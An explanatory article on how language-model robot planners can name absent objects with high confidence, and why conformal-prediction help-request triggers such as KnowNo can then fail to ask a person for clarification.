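# Why confident hallucinated objects evade uncertainty-triggered help requests in robot planners

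## Robot planners and hallucinated objects

A robot planner is software that turns an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps a robot can carry out. Since about 2022, many research robots have used a large language model as the planner, or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. In SayCan, an early example described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), a language model chose among skills the robot had already learned. These models already contain a lot of everyday knowledge, so nobody has to program in the fact that milk is usually in the fridge. But that knowledge is about kitchens in general and may not match the kitchen the robot is in.

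*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies how planners go wrong when the instruction does not match the room. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the knives in the dishwasher, but the kitchen has no dishwasher. The planner may include one in the plan anyway, and the robot may then put sharp knives into an empty cabinet or press buttons on a bare wall.

Some robots stop and ask a person for help when the planner's confidence is spread over several possible next steps. Whether this safeguard helps here depends on where the dishwasher entered the plan and on what the confidence measures.

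### From camera image to motor skill

In the usual design, a camera photographs the kitchen and a perception module, often an object detector, turns the image into a scene description, which lists the objects it has found. In Chakraborty and colleagues' set-up, each entry contains the object's name, its current state and its possible states. A chair might be listed as "clean", with "grabbed" and "occupied" among its possible states.

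Other systems store more geometry. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a scene graph, a network of objects and the relations between them. For every object, the graph stores an identifier, a position in space, a bounding box and a numerical code for finding the object from a verbal description. The system determines the relations with simple geometric rules. For example, a cup is "on" a table if its centre lies above the table's surface. In *SG-CoT* (2026), the planner starts with the list of detected objects and then queries the graph for details, such as the names of all red objects.

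*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for help requests. Its planner receives a single block of text containing the robot's observation, the person's instruction, and a few sample plans from other situations. A planner of this kind has no access to the kitchen itself, so if the text lists the wrong objects, it has no other information with which to correct the list.

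The planner outputs the next step in words, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". Some planners instead output a more formal goal, such as the knives having the relation "inside" to the dishwasher. A low-level motor skill then converts the step into movement of the arm and gripper. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a mistake in the goal carries through to every later stage.

Newer planners look at the images themselves. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind pairs a planner, called the orchestrator, with a separate action model. To pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator checks the travel itinerary and the weather forecast and sends the action model instructions like "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks this down into steps such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and then into motions such as closing the gripper. *Introducing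 Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) later announced a newer planner with better video understanding and tool use, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a more dexterous action model.

Separating perception from planning is a design choice, and some systems combine the two to some degree. In *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey that still treats perception, planning and control separately, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can produce gripper commands directly from images without task-specific training. It succeeded on about 22% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks, ahead of several models trained specifically for robots. A planner that works directly from images may not produce a written list of objects before it plans. Skipping the list removes one source of error, but also the place where a person could most easily have spotted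 that error.

### Hallucination, prior, confidence and calibration

The term "object hallucination" comes from research on image captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) measured it as the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the picture. For a robot, a hallucinated object is one that the plan or the scene description wrongly treats as present.

Under that definition, whether an object is hallucinated depends on what is actually in the room. Chakraborty and colleagues instead compare the plan with the scene description, which is reasonable in their experiments because they edit the descriptions themselves and know exactly what each one contains. On a working robot, the description may not match the room. The definition also covers only objects that the planner "treats as present," so a planner that replies "there is no dishwasher here" has mentioned a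 dishwasher without hallucinating one.

A prior is an expectation that a model brings from its training rather than from observing the scene. For example, a model may expect a kitchen to have a dishwasher, or a sink to have dish soap nearby. Priors are useful, and some planners explicitly treat them as guesses. In *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (2026), a language model proposes likely places for objects the robot has not yet seen, and the robot updates this "belief graph" as it observes more. A prior-consistent hallucination occurs when a plan treats such a guess as fact and so includes an invented object that would be normal for the scene or the task. An invented dishwasher fits this definition in a kitchen, but in a garden shed it does so only if the task is to wash dishes.

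The planner's confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that it assigns to a candidate step. The score is usually a token probability. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens and compute a probability for each possible next token. The score therefore reflects how probable the model rates one continuation relative to the others, given the text or images it has received, and does not measure what is in the kitchen.

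Detectors score how well a patch of the image matches a word, and these scores are easy to confuse with the planner's own confidence. They often don't reach the planner. The entries that Chakraborty and colleagues describe have a field for an object's state but none for how sure the perception module was that the object exists. The planner therefore receives the same entry for a "dishwasher" that barely passed the detector's threshold as for an unmistakable one.

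Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: in a well-calibrated planner, steps scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. This is a property of many steps taken together. Suppose a planner gives 100 steps a score of 0.95, and 95 of them turn out right. Its calibration at that level is perfect, and the five wrong steps carry exactly the same score as the rest. All five could involve missing dishwashers. (Ren and colleagues use "calibrated confidence" differently, for a robot that asks for help often enough to reach a success rate the user has chosen.)

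### Four ways to go wrong

The simplest error comes from an unclear instruction and involves no hallucinated object. In an example from Ren and colleagues, someone asks a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. All of these objects exist, and the robot only needs to know which bowl the person meant. A wrong choice could damage the microwave or start a fire. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) adds a variant in which the words don't identify anything specific, such as "move that over there" with no pointing gesture. The person can clear up either instruction with one short answer.

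The dishwasher example differs because the instruction is clear but names an object that is absent, perhaps because the person was thinking of another kitchen. Yeke and colleagues call this a missing referent, and their example is a request for a rubber duck where there is no duck. The false assumption starts with the person and becomes a hallucination only if the planner carries it into the plan. The robot should abstain, which means withholding the action and declining, reporting the problem or asking for clarification.

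Sometimes the planner itself adds an absent object. Suppose the person says only "clean the knives", the scene description lists knives, a sink and a sponge, and the planner's next step is "open the dishwasher". Chakraborty and colleagues found that planners are prone to this when a task leaves a lot unsaid. For example, "write an email" implies a computer and a keyboard, whether or not the room has them. Planners still need to fill in missing steps to be useful, because no instruction spells out every one.

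Finally, the perception module may list an object that is not there. For example, a detector mistakes a cabinet door for the front of a dishwasher, "dishwasher" goes into the scene description, and the planner uses it like any other entry. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) describes how a prior can cause this kind of error before planning begins. The robot stores captions of what it has seen, and a language model searches them for a requested object. If the captions mention a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, the model may infer that dish soap is there too. On recorded scans of apartments, this caption-based search correctly rejected at most 9% of requests for absent objects.

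Detectors that work directly on images have a related weakness. Many of them search a picture for whatever words they are given, and *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) notes that such detectors frequently produce false positives on unfamiliar objects. If the robot passes the word "dishwasher" from the instruction to its detector, the detector may report a dishwasher that isn't there, which would seem to confirm the person's false assumption. The plan would then agree with the scene description, and the planner would have made no mistake by the measure Chakraborty and colleagues use, even though the knives would still end up in the cabinet.

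### Cases that test the definitions

An object can be present but out of view. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot told to "pick up the toy car from under the table" when it cannot see the car from where it stands. They class this as uncertainty, a lack of information about the world, and reserve "ambiguity" for instructions with more than one reading. They suggest that the robot move and look.

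*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a similar distinction for captions, between objects that are definitely not in the image and objects whose existence the image cannot confirm. A plan to fetch an unseen toy car contains a hallucinated object if the car is in the garden, but not if it is under the table. So "scene" has to mean the space in which the robot is working, not the current camera frame, and a planner that assumes an unseen object is there can avoid hallucinating by being right by luck.

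A detector can also report an object that is present but put it in the wrong place. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) reports simulations in which grocery items were hidden behind rows of other food items. In the most crowded scenes, the detector Grounding DINO still reported the hidden target about nine times in ten, because it had responded to similar items nearby. A scene description built from these detections would correctly list a soup can but give it another item's location. This perception error would lead a robot to grab the wrong item, but it does not involve an invented object.

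A planner can also be counted as hallucinating when it only uses a different name for a real object. One planner used both "pail" and "bucket" for the same object in a single plan. In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced "washing machine" with "washer" in the scene description and counted it as a hallucination if the planner still used "washing machine". This mismatch matters in practice because software that matches names exactly will not find the machine, but the machine is in the room, so under the definition here this is a naming error. Early caption research had the same problem when people wrote "table" for coffee tables that the dataset had not labelled as dining tables. Any hallucination rate that includes synonyms therefore counts some objects that are present.

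A plan can also be bad when every object it names is real. In the HEAL study, one planner was told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, and it turned on the shower. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) separates hallucinations from execution errors with real objects, such as taking an apple out of a container that is still closed. Yeke and colleagues give the example of a request to put a keyboard inside a cup. A grounding check, which tests whether the objects in a plan are really in the scene, would not catch any of these plans because none involves a hallucinated object.

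### When the planner is wrong without doubt

These robots ask for help when the planner is uncertain, meaning only that its scores do not single out one step. KnowNo sets the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples. If there are two bowls on the counter, the scores can be split between the plastic bowl and the metal one, and the robot asks the person which one they mean. But "Put the knives in the dishwasher" has one obvious reading, so a planner can give that step a score close to 1 even in a kitchen where it is impossible.

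Ren and colleagues knew that language models confidently refer to objects that are not in the scene, and they hypothesised that modelling the planner's uncertainty would alleviate the problem. That could be right in some cases. If the dishwasher is missing, for example, the planner might split its confidence between the dishwasher and the sink, and the robot would then ask for help. But the hypothesis requires the scores to spread out when an object is missing, and the definition of a confidence score does not guarantee this. The planner could instead assign high confidence to an action involving the missing object, and the robot would not ask for help.

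## How a robot planner decides to ask for help

SayCan and similar early planners carried out whichever step scored highest and had no way to ask for clarification. Other planners could ask, but engineers had to write their prompts carefully to keep them from asking too often. KnowNo, the method from Ren and colleagues, uses a numerical rule instead. Before each step, the planner answers a multiple-choice question about what to do next, and the robot asks a person for help unless exactly one answer scores high enough. Later methods changed how the planner scores the answers, but most kept this rule.

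### The next step as a multiple-choice question

KnowNo queries the planner twice. The first query prompts it to write four different candidate steps, labelled A to D. The software then adds a fifth option, E, which reads "an option not listed here". In practice it also shuffles the options, because language models can favour particular letters. The second query presents all five options and prompts the planner for the letter of the correct one. The confidence scores are the probabilities that the planner assigns to the five letters, scaled to add up to 1.

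Scoring letters instead of whole sentences keeps an option's length from affecting its score. A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities even when they describe the same action. When Ren and colleagues used sentence scores in tests with vague quantities, where the options varied most in length, the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time with letter scores.

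Option E is the correct answer when none of the four written steps is right, in which case the person supplies the missing action. If the planner writes four ways of using a dishwasher that isn't there, E is correct, but it can lead to a question only if the planner gives it a high enough score.

Nothing at this stage checks the options against the scene. One of the paper's sample prompts describes a counter with two drawers, top and middle, and a person who wants the Coke put in "the drawer". One of the planner's options is to put it in the bottom drawer, which isn't in the description. Only a low score would keep the robot from looking for that drawer.

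### From scores to a threshold

How high is high enough? KnowNo answers this with conformal prediction, which needs a set of calibration cases: situations for which a person has already marked the correct option. For each case, the software computes a nonconformity score:

s = 1 − f(x, y)

Here x is the situation, y is the correct option, and f(x, y) is the planner's confidence score for that option. A nonconformity score near 0 means the planner gave the correct option high confidence, and a score near 1 means it gave that option almost none.

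The user then chooses a tolerated failure rate, written ε. With N calibration cases, the software sorts the nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". Call this value q. In a new situation, the prediction set contains every option whose confidence score is at least 1 − q:

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q }

If the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the following coverage statement holds:

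P(the correct option is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

The proof starts from the fact that, before anyone looks at the new case, its nonconformity score is equally likely to fall at any of the N + 1 possible ranks among the others. The chance that it falls at or below rank k is therefore at least k/(N + 1), and the formula for k makes this at least 1 − ε. The proof doesn't require the planner's scores to be accurate. If a planner often gives the right answer a low score, the threshold ends up lower, so more options get through and the robot asks for help more often.

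### An example with 19 cases

With 19 calibration cases and a tolerated failure rate of 0.2, the rank is ⌈20 × 0.8⌉ = 16. If the 16th smallest nonconformity score is 0.70, the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so the planner gave the correct option a score of 0.30 or more in at least 16 of the 19 cases.

Suppose someone asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave. The planner gives the plastic bowl 0.52 and the metal bowl 0.41, and the other three options share the remaining 0.07. Both bowls pass the 0.30 threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. Later the person asks for a piece of fruit, and there is one apple on the counter. The planner gives "pick up the apple" 0.93. No other option can reach the threshold, so the robot picks up the apple without asking.

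The scores add up to 1, so if one option scores above 0.70, all the others combined score less than 0.30. With this threshold, a single score above 0.70 therefore always prevents a question, whether the option is an apple on the counter or a dishwasher that doesn't exist.

If the user lowers the chosen failure rate, ε, to 0.05, the rank becomes 19, and the threshold depends on the worst calibration case. Below 0.05, the rank would be 20, but there are only 19 scores. The planner can then guarantee the failure rate only by including every option every time, so a stricter target needs more labelled examples.

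If the scores are spread so thinly that no option reaches the threshold, the prediction set is empty. The robot still asks for help, but the person has no options to choose from and stops the robot.

When two or more options pass, the software turns them into a question, such as "Which one, plastic or metal?" The person picks the correct option if it is in the set and otherwise halts the robot. If the person always answers correctly, the planner can fail only when the correct option is missing from the set. Ren and colleagues use this to turn a statement about prediction sets into one about completed tasks, assuming that the text given to the planner describes the objects correctly and that the motor skills work.

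### Plans with several steps

A robot clearing a table makes many decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. The steps are therefore not independent, so the counting argument above doesn't apply to them directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of these methods, also notes that the statistical assumption behind KnowNo is less plausible for sequences of decisions.

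Ren and colleagues get around this by treating each complete task as one calibration case. The confidence score of a task is the lowest score that any of its correct steps received:

f(task) = min over all steps t of f(xₜ, yₜ)

If the correct steps in a three-step task scored 0.95, 0.35 and 0.80, the task gets the lowest score, 0.35, and its nonconformity score is 0.65. The software computes the threshold from these task scores and applies it at every step. The lowest-scoring correct step passes the threshold exactly when all the correct steps do, so the robot can check each step as it comes and still have the guarantee for the whole task. However, the lowest of several scores is usually lower than a typical one, so the threshold is lower and the robot asks more questions.

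Sometimes more than one option is acceptable, as when a person asks for a soda and would be happy with a Coke or a Sprite. In these cases, calibration uses the acceptable option that scored highest. The prediction set then needs to contain only that option, and the robot can hand over the Coke without asking.

### Other ways to trigger a question

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several alternatives. In the simplest, the planner reports its own uncertainty. It proposes one action, the software adds the action to the prompt, and the planner labels it "Certain" or "Uncertain" after seeing a few labelled examples. This worked well at some success levels, but the user can't set a target success rate, and the person asked for help receives no list of options.

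Another alternative is to have the planner write out the prediction set itself, for example "A, C, D". This method performed worst, and in the tests with vague spatial instructions it led to the right result only 35% of the time.

A third method uses the same letter scores as KnowNo but adds them up, starting with the highest, and includes options until the total exceeds the target success rate. Suppose the target is 80% and the scores are 0.70, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. The first option alone falls short of 0.80, so the method includes the second and the robot asks. With the threshold of 0.30 from the example above, KnowNo includes only the first option and the robot acts. The cumulative method treats the scores as if they were well calibrated, so it can miss the target or ask more often than it needs to. A variant that needs more computation replaced the scores with the share of 20 differently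 prompted runs in which the model chose each letter.

Each of these triggers relies only on information from the planner, whether its probabilities, its written answers or its consistency across prompts. None of them involves observing the scene again.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model, and 400 calibration cases for each setting. Labelling them took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step tasks. The researchers set the threshold slightly more cautiously than the formula requires, so that the target would hold with 99% probability for the particular 400 cases they drew.

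In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The researchers made the instructions unclear in three ways. Some used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, some gave a vague quantity, such as "a few blocks", and some gave a vague position, such as "next to the green bowl" when the person had a particular side in mind. The target success rate was 85%, and each method ran 200 trials in each setting. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It asked for help in 18% of the trials with unusual names, 69% of those with vague positions and 79% of those with vague quantities. It therefore asked much more often when the instruction was more ambiguous, as a test for ambiguity should.

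In the second experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's preferences, only some of which the planner knew. Each trial involved three items. In the third experiment, a mobile robot at a counter in an office kitchen fetched objects or put them in drawers and bins. The table compares KnowNo with the cumulative method, which Ren and colleagues adjusted to produce about the same share of correct plans.

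| Experiment | Trigger | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Cumulative scores | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Cumulative scores | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reduced the help rate by 14 percentage points compared with other triggers in both experiments. The paper reports an overall reduction of 10 to 24%, with the 24% coming from the simulation at certain success levels. The robots still asked at least one question in 92% of trials in the sorting experiment. In the kitchen, most failures to complete a correctly planned task came from the motor skills, which worked about 86% of the time.

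The guarantee also held with a weaker planner. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E regardless of their content, but KnowNo still produced correct plans in 87% of the kitchen tasks by asking for help in 86% of them.

The kitchen experiment covered a wider range of unclear instructions than the simulation. A person might say "put the Coke in the drawer" without saying which drawer, or mention an apple and a bottle of water and add "it is rotten, can you dispose of it?" Some instructions left room for an unsafe choice, such as putting the metal bowl in the microwave. Others were open-ended, such as a request for "something with a kick", which could mean Red Bull or jalapeño chips. Some requests were clear. In a smaller experiment with a two-armed robot, the planner had to work out which arm to use when the person hadn't said where they were standing.

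None of the instruction types that Ren and colleagues list involves a missing object. They also kept some perception errors out of the tests. Their detector had trouble telling the toy peanut butter from the toy meat patty, so they avoided putting both in the same scene. That is a sensible way to isolate the planner's uncertainty about instructions, but the success rates above are therefore very limited evidence of how a robot performs when its scene description is wrong or when a person asks for something that isn't there.

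This focus on unclear instructions is common in the field. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) published *AmbiK*, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous kitchen tasks, because researchers had been testing their methods on different datasets. They sort the ambiguous tasks by whether the missing information concerns personal preferences, common-sense knowledge or safety.

One of KnowNo's kitchen examples shows how a prior can prevent a question even when all the objects are real. The counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips, and the person said "put the soda in the drawer", which could have meant either soda and either of two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot acted without asking. The person happened to want that, and the trial counted as a success. The researchers attribute the result to the model's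 bias towards top drawers. With the cumulative method, the set contained three options in the same situation, so the robot would have asked.

### Adding an explanation before the scores

The first of the later methods tries to improve the scores by having the planner reason before scoring. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) built a collection of 400 example tasks for which people had marked the valid options. For each task, a language model wrote an explanation of why those options were valid. When the robot receives a new instruction, the software finds the three most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. The planner then writes its options and an explanation before scoring the letters. The remaining steps are the same as in KnowNo, using 1 minus the score of the correct option, the same rank formula and the same rule for asking.

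Liang and colleagues also argued that success and help rates don't show whether a robot asks at the right time. They added an "overask" rate, which is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asks anyway, and an "overstep" rate, which is the share of wrong choices among the cases in which the robot is certain. On 200 kitchen tasks with extra safety hazards, using GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85%, they obtained the following results:

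| Method | Success | Help | Overask | Overstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with the threshold | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning without the threshold | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The explanations mainly saved the person's time, because the robot asked far fewer unnecessary questions. The overstep rate also fell, but the number of confident mistakes hardly changed because the robot acted alone more often. KnowNo acted without asking on at most 22.5% of tasks and was wrong in 35.3% of those cases, or no more than about 8 confident mistakes per 100 tasks. Introspective planning acted alone on 37% of tasks and was wrong in 21.6% of those cases, which is also about 8 per 100.

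In the last row of the table, the planner wrote its explanation and then named the acceptable options directly, with no threshold, and made only about one confident mistake per 100 tasks. This version has no statistical guarantee, but the result suggests that the software loses some of the useful information in an explanation when it reduces the explanation to five letter scores.

An explanation could help with a missing dishwasher, since it might include the fact that the scene description doesn't list one. But the threshold applies only to the resulting scores, so the robot asks for help only if this changes them enough. Liang and colleagues caution that their method can't distinguish kinds of uncertainty, and that this could lead to unsafe behaviour in safety-critical systems.

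### Several robots and a fixed list of options

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to teams. Each robot has its own language model, and the robots choose their actions in turn, each seeing the choices made before it. As in KnowNo, the score of a whole mission is the lowest score of any correct choice, but here it is taken across all robots as well as all steps. A robot with several options in its prediction set can first have the team choose again in a different order, and it asks a person only if that fails.

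In 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots, a target success rate of 90% led to an actual rate of 94.6%, and a target of 95% led to 96.6%. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, the robots asked for help with 4.4% of their decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. With Llama 2-7b, a much smaller model, they asked for help with 25% and 40%. In the original experiments, a weaker planner also reached the target by asking for help more often.

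The team method also changes where the options come from. In KnowNo the planner writes them, whereas here the software combines every available skill with every known object, which gave 28 options in the experiments. The planner can only pick from this list, so it can't invent a dishwasher. Wang and colleagues say this partly reduces the risk of hallucination, and it does protect against objects that the planner would otherwise add by itself.

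However, the safeguard depends on the list of objects. The method assumes that the labels and positions of all objects are known in advance, so if a detector mistook a cabinet for a dishwasher, "go to the dishwasher" would be one of the options. If a person asked for a dishwasher that wasn't on the list, the planner would have to choose among the listed objects, and it could still score one of them highly and act on it.

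The reordering experiments show that the scores can change even when the scene does not. In one mission, a robot had to fetch a bottle of water from a closed fridge, and its prediction set contained both "go to the water bottle" and "go to the fridge". When another robot chose first in the same kitchen, with a nearly identical prompt, that robot's set contained only the fridge. The same thing happened in two of the five missions the researchers tried. Here the reordering removed an unnecessary question, but it also shows that a small change in the text can determine whether a robot asks for help.

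### Training the planner to ask less

The methods so far leave the language model itself unchanged. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead trained the model to produce smaller prediction sets. During training, the software regularly recomputes the threshold from a calibration set. It then adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, score of the strongest wrong option − threshold)

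The penalty applies only when the correct option already passes the threshold, so the model learns to find the correct option first and then to lower the scores of the other options. Once in use, the robot follows the same rule as before for deciding when to ask for help.

The researchers tested this with Gemma3-1B, a small language model, in a simulated grid world with keys, balls, boxes and doors. With a target success rate of 95%, the help rate was 12.7% after ordinary training and 9.7% after training with the penalty. Both versions succeeded on 98.7% of missions, but the penalty raised the share completed without any question from 41.2% to 49.8%. In another test with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, which the model hadn't seen in training, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6%, and the success rate stayed above the target. In these tests, a text description told the planner which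 objects were around it, so the results don't show how the sharper scores would affect the planner when an object is missing.

The most informative result for hallucinated objects comes from the same model before training. It was confidently wrong on every test question, yet the robot asked for help at every step because the model had also been wrong in the calibration cases. It had given the correct options there such low scores that the threshold fell until all six possible actions passed it.

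A confident error can lead to a question, but only if similar errors were common enough in the calibration cases. In the 19-case example, suppose some of the cases involve a missing dishwasher, and the planner gives the correct response a score of only 0.02 in each, so their nonconformity scores are 0.98. If there are three such cases and the others stay at or below 0.70, those three take ranks 17 to 19 and the threshold stays at 0.30. With a fourth, the score at rank 16 becomes 0.98 and the threshold drops to 0.02. The robot would then ask whenever a second option scored at least 0.02, even if the dishwasher scored 0.93. It would also ask many unnecessary questions about ordinary tasks, because the same threshold applies to every task.

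### Does the trigger still depend only on the planner?

Introspective planning gives the planner more to read before it scores the options, the team method restricts which options it can score, and CoFineLLM trains it to score them differently. In all three methods, the decision to ask still depends only on how many of the planner's own scores pass the threshold.

Some newer methods move away from this. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a separate vision-language model, called a verifier, scores the options while the robot works. The calibration penalises the verifier for leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all the plausible choices instead of guessing what the person wants. The rank formula is the same as KnowNo's, but the verifier receives the robot's current observations, so it may be able to detect that the dishwasher is missing.

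*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead calibrates the threshold by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed. It works with models that turn images and instructions directly into movement. Confidently reaching for a missing object during calibration would therefore count as a failure, even if the robot's plan had looked reasonable. Once the robot is in use, though, it still asks an expert only when the model's uncertainty is high enough. LAP, another variant, adds a separate score for whether each action is feasible.

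## Why absent objects can be named with high confidence

A planner's score for "open the dishwasher" reflects how likely those words are, which depends on the model's training and the person's wording as well as the contents of the room. Training and wording together can push the score close to 1 even in a kitchen without a dishwasher.

### Expected objects and mentioned objects

Vision-language models learn to predict text from written material and large numbers of captioned pictures, in which some things, such as kitchens and microwaves, often appear together. A model that has learned this pairing can rate "microwave" as a likely word in a kitchen description before the image contributes anything. As *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) notes, a claim can then receive a high probability even when the image provides little evidence for it.

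In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 about a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. Its answer was "seven", both with and without the picture.

The POPE benchmark can be used to compare expected and unexpected objects. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there an elephant in the image?" The absent objects in these questions are selected at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, had four models state their confidence as a percentage. They then measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with 0 being perfect.

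| Model | Random objects | Common objects | Objects that fit the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

In three of the four models, the error was larger when the absent objects were ones a model might expect. The figures for the two Qwen models warrant some caution. Qwen2-VL's highest-confidence answer was correct in only 4 to 11% of cases, while guessing on yes-or-no questions would be correct about half the time, so the model may have had trouble with the confidence format. InternVL2 used the format much more successfully, and its error still more than doubled between the first column and the last.

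The instruction can also raise the score by naming the object. A language model often repeats words from its prompt, and a plan for "put the knives in the dishwasher" would normally contain the word "dishwasher". People also mostly ask for things that exist, so it is reasonable to believe them.

### Weighing the prior against the image

Bayes' rule describes how an expectation and an observation should combine. It is easiest to use with odds:

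odds after looking = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance, before anyone looks, that the kitchen has a dishwasher, divided by the chance that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is how often a given image would occur in kitchens with a dishwasher, divided by how often it would occur in kitchens without one.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose nine out of ten kitchens have a dishwasher, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. The camera image shows a row of cabinet fronts and no obvious dishwasher, and such an image is three times as likely in a kitchen without one. The evidence is therefore 1 to 3 against:

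9 × 1/3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%. Counting kitchens gives the same answer. Out of 100 kitchens, 90 have a dishwasher and 10 don't. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second produce an image like this, the image could come from 9 kitchens with a dishwasher or 3 without, so the probability of a dishwasher is 9 out of 12, or 75%.

This calculation uses all the evidence in the image, and a dishwasher is still more likely than not. A planner that assumed there was one would be wrong in 3 of those 12 kitchens. Some confident errors therefore occur even when a planner weighs the evidence correctly and makes a reasonable assumption.

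A model can also give the image too little weight. An exponent w on the likelihood ratio represents this:

odds after looking = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

With w = 1 the image counts fully, and with w = 0 it doesn't count at all, which leaves the original 90%. If the image counts for only one fifth of its proper weight, w is 0.2:

9 × (1/3)^0.2 ≈ 7.2

The probability is now about 88%, so the image has barely changed it. The difference between full weight and w = 0.2 is much larger when the evidence is strong. Suppose the robot has photographed every wall, and the pictures are 90 times as likely in a kitchen without a dishwasher as in one with a dishwasher. With full weight, the probability that there is a dishwasher falls to about 9%. With w = 0.2, it is still about 79%.

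The person's request also affects the odds. If people were five times as likely to mention a dishwasher in a kitchen that has one as in a kitchen without one, the prior odds would rise from 9:1 to 45:1. Giving the original image full weight would then lower them to 15:1, or about a 94% chance that the kitchen has a dishwasher.

These percentages are probabilities that a dishwasher exists, whereas a planner's confidence score rates one step against other steps. An ordinary planner does not explicitly do this multiplication. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a separate detector for absent objects in captions. The detector bases its prior on how late a word appears in the caption and how often the caption repeats it, since absent objects tend to appear late and only once. It then multiplies the prior by a likelihood ratio based on signals inside the model.

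### Does the image count for too little?

Several experiments compare a model's output with and without the image. Ren, Yu and colleagues measured how much LLaVA-1.5's answer probabilities differed from those its language component produced from the text alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 1.20 for correct answers on POPE and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the image changed the output less when the model was wrong.

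*Revisit What You See* (2025) reports a similar comparison for captions. Across all the words in a set of captions, adding the image shifted probability towards objects that were present. At the 190 points where the model had named an absent object, there was no detectable shift towards present objects. This is partly a selection effect, because the researchers chose those points for the model's errors. Both experiments are consistent with a weight below 1, but neither measures it, and the 0.2 above is only an illustration.

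Ren, Yu and colleagues went further and concluded that the language component is the main source of object hallucinations. They tested LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, the part that processes the image, on questions the full model had answered wrongly. In 83% of cases, the encoder alone judged correctly whether the object was present. The other figures they report weaken this evidence. A precision of 84% and a recall of 98% imply that the object was present in about 82% of these questions, assuming that "present" counts as the positive answer, as it normally does on POPE. Always answering "yes" would have done almost as well as the encoder, which recognised only about 15% of the absent objects as absent. The test mostly shows that the full model overlooks real objects, and it provides little evidence about invented ones.

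*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that real and absent objects received about the same amount of attention in the layers of LLaVA-1.5 where the image matters most. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The study measured these weights while the model described 500 everyday photographs. The result is evidence against the common explanation that models hallucinate objects because they give too little attention to the image.

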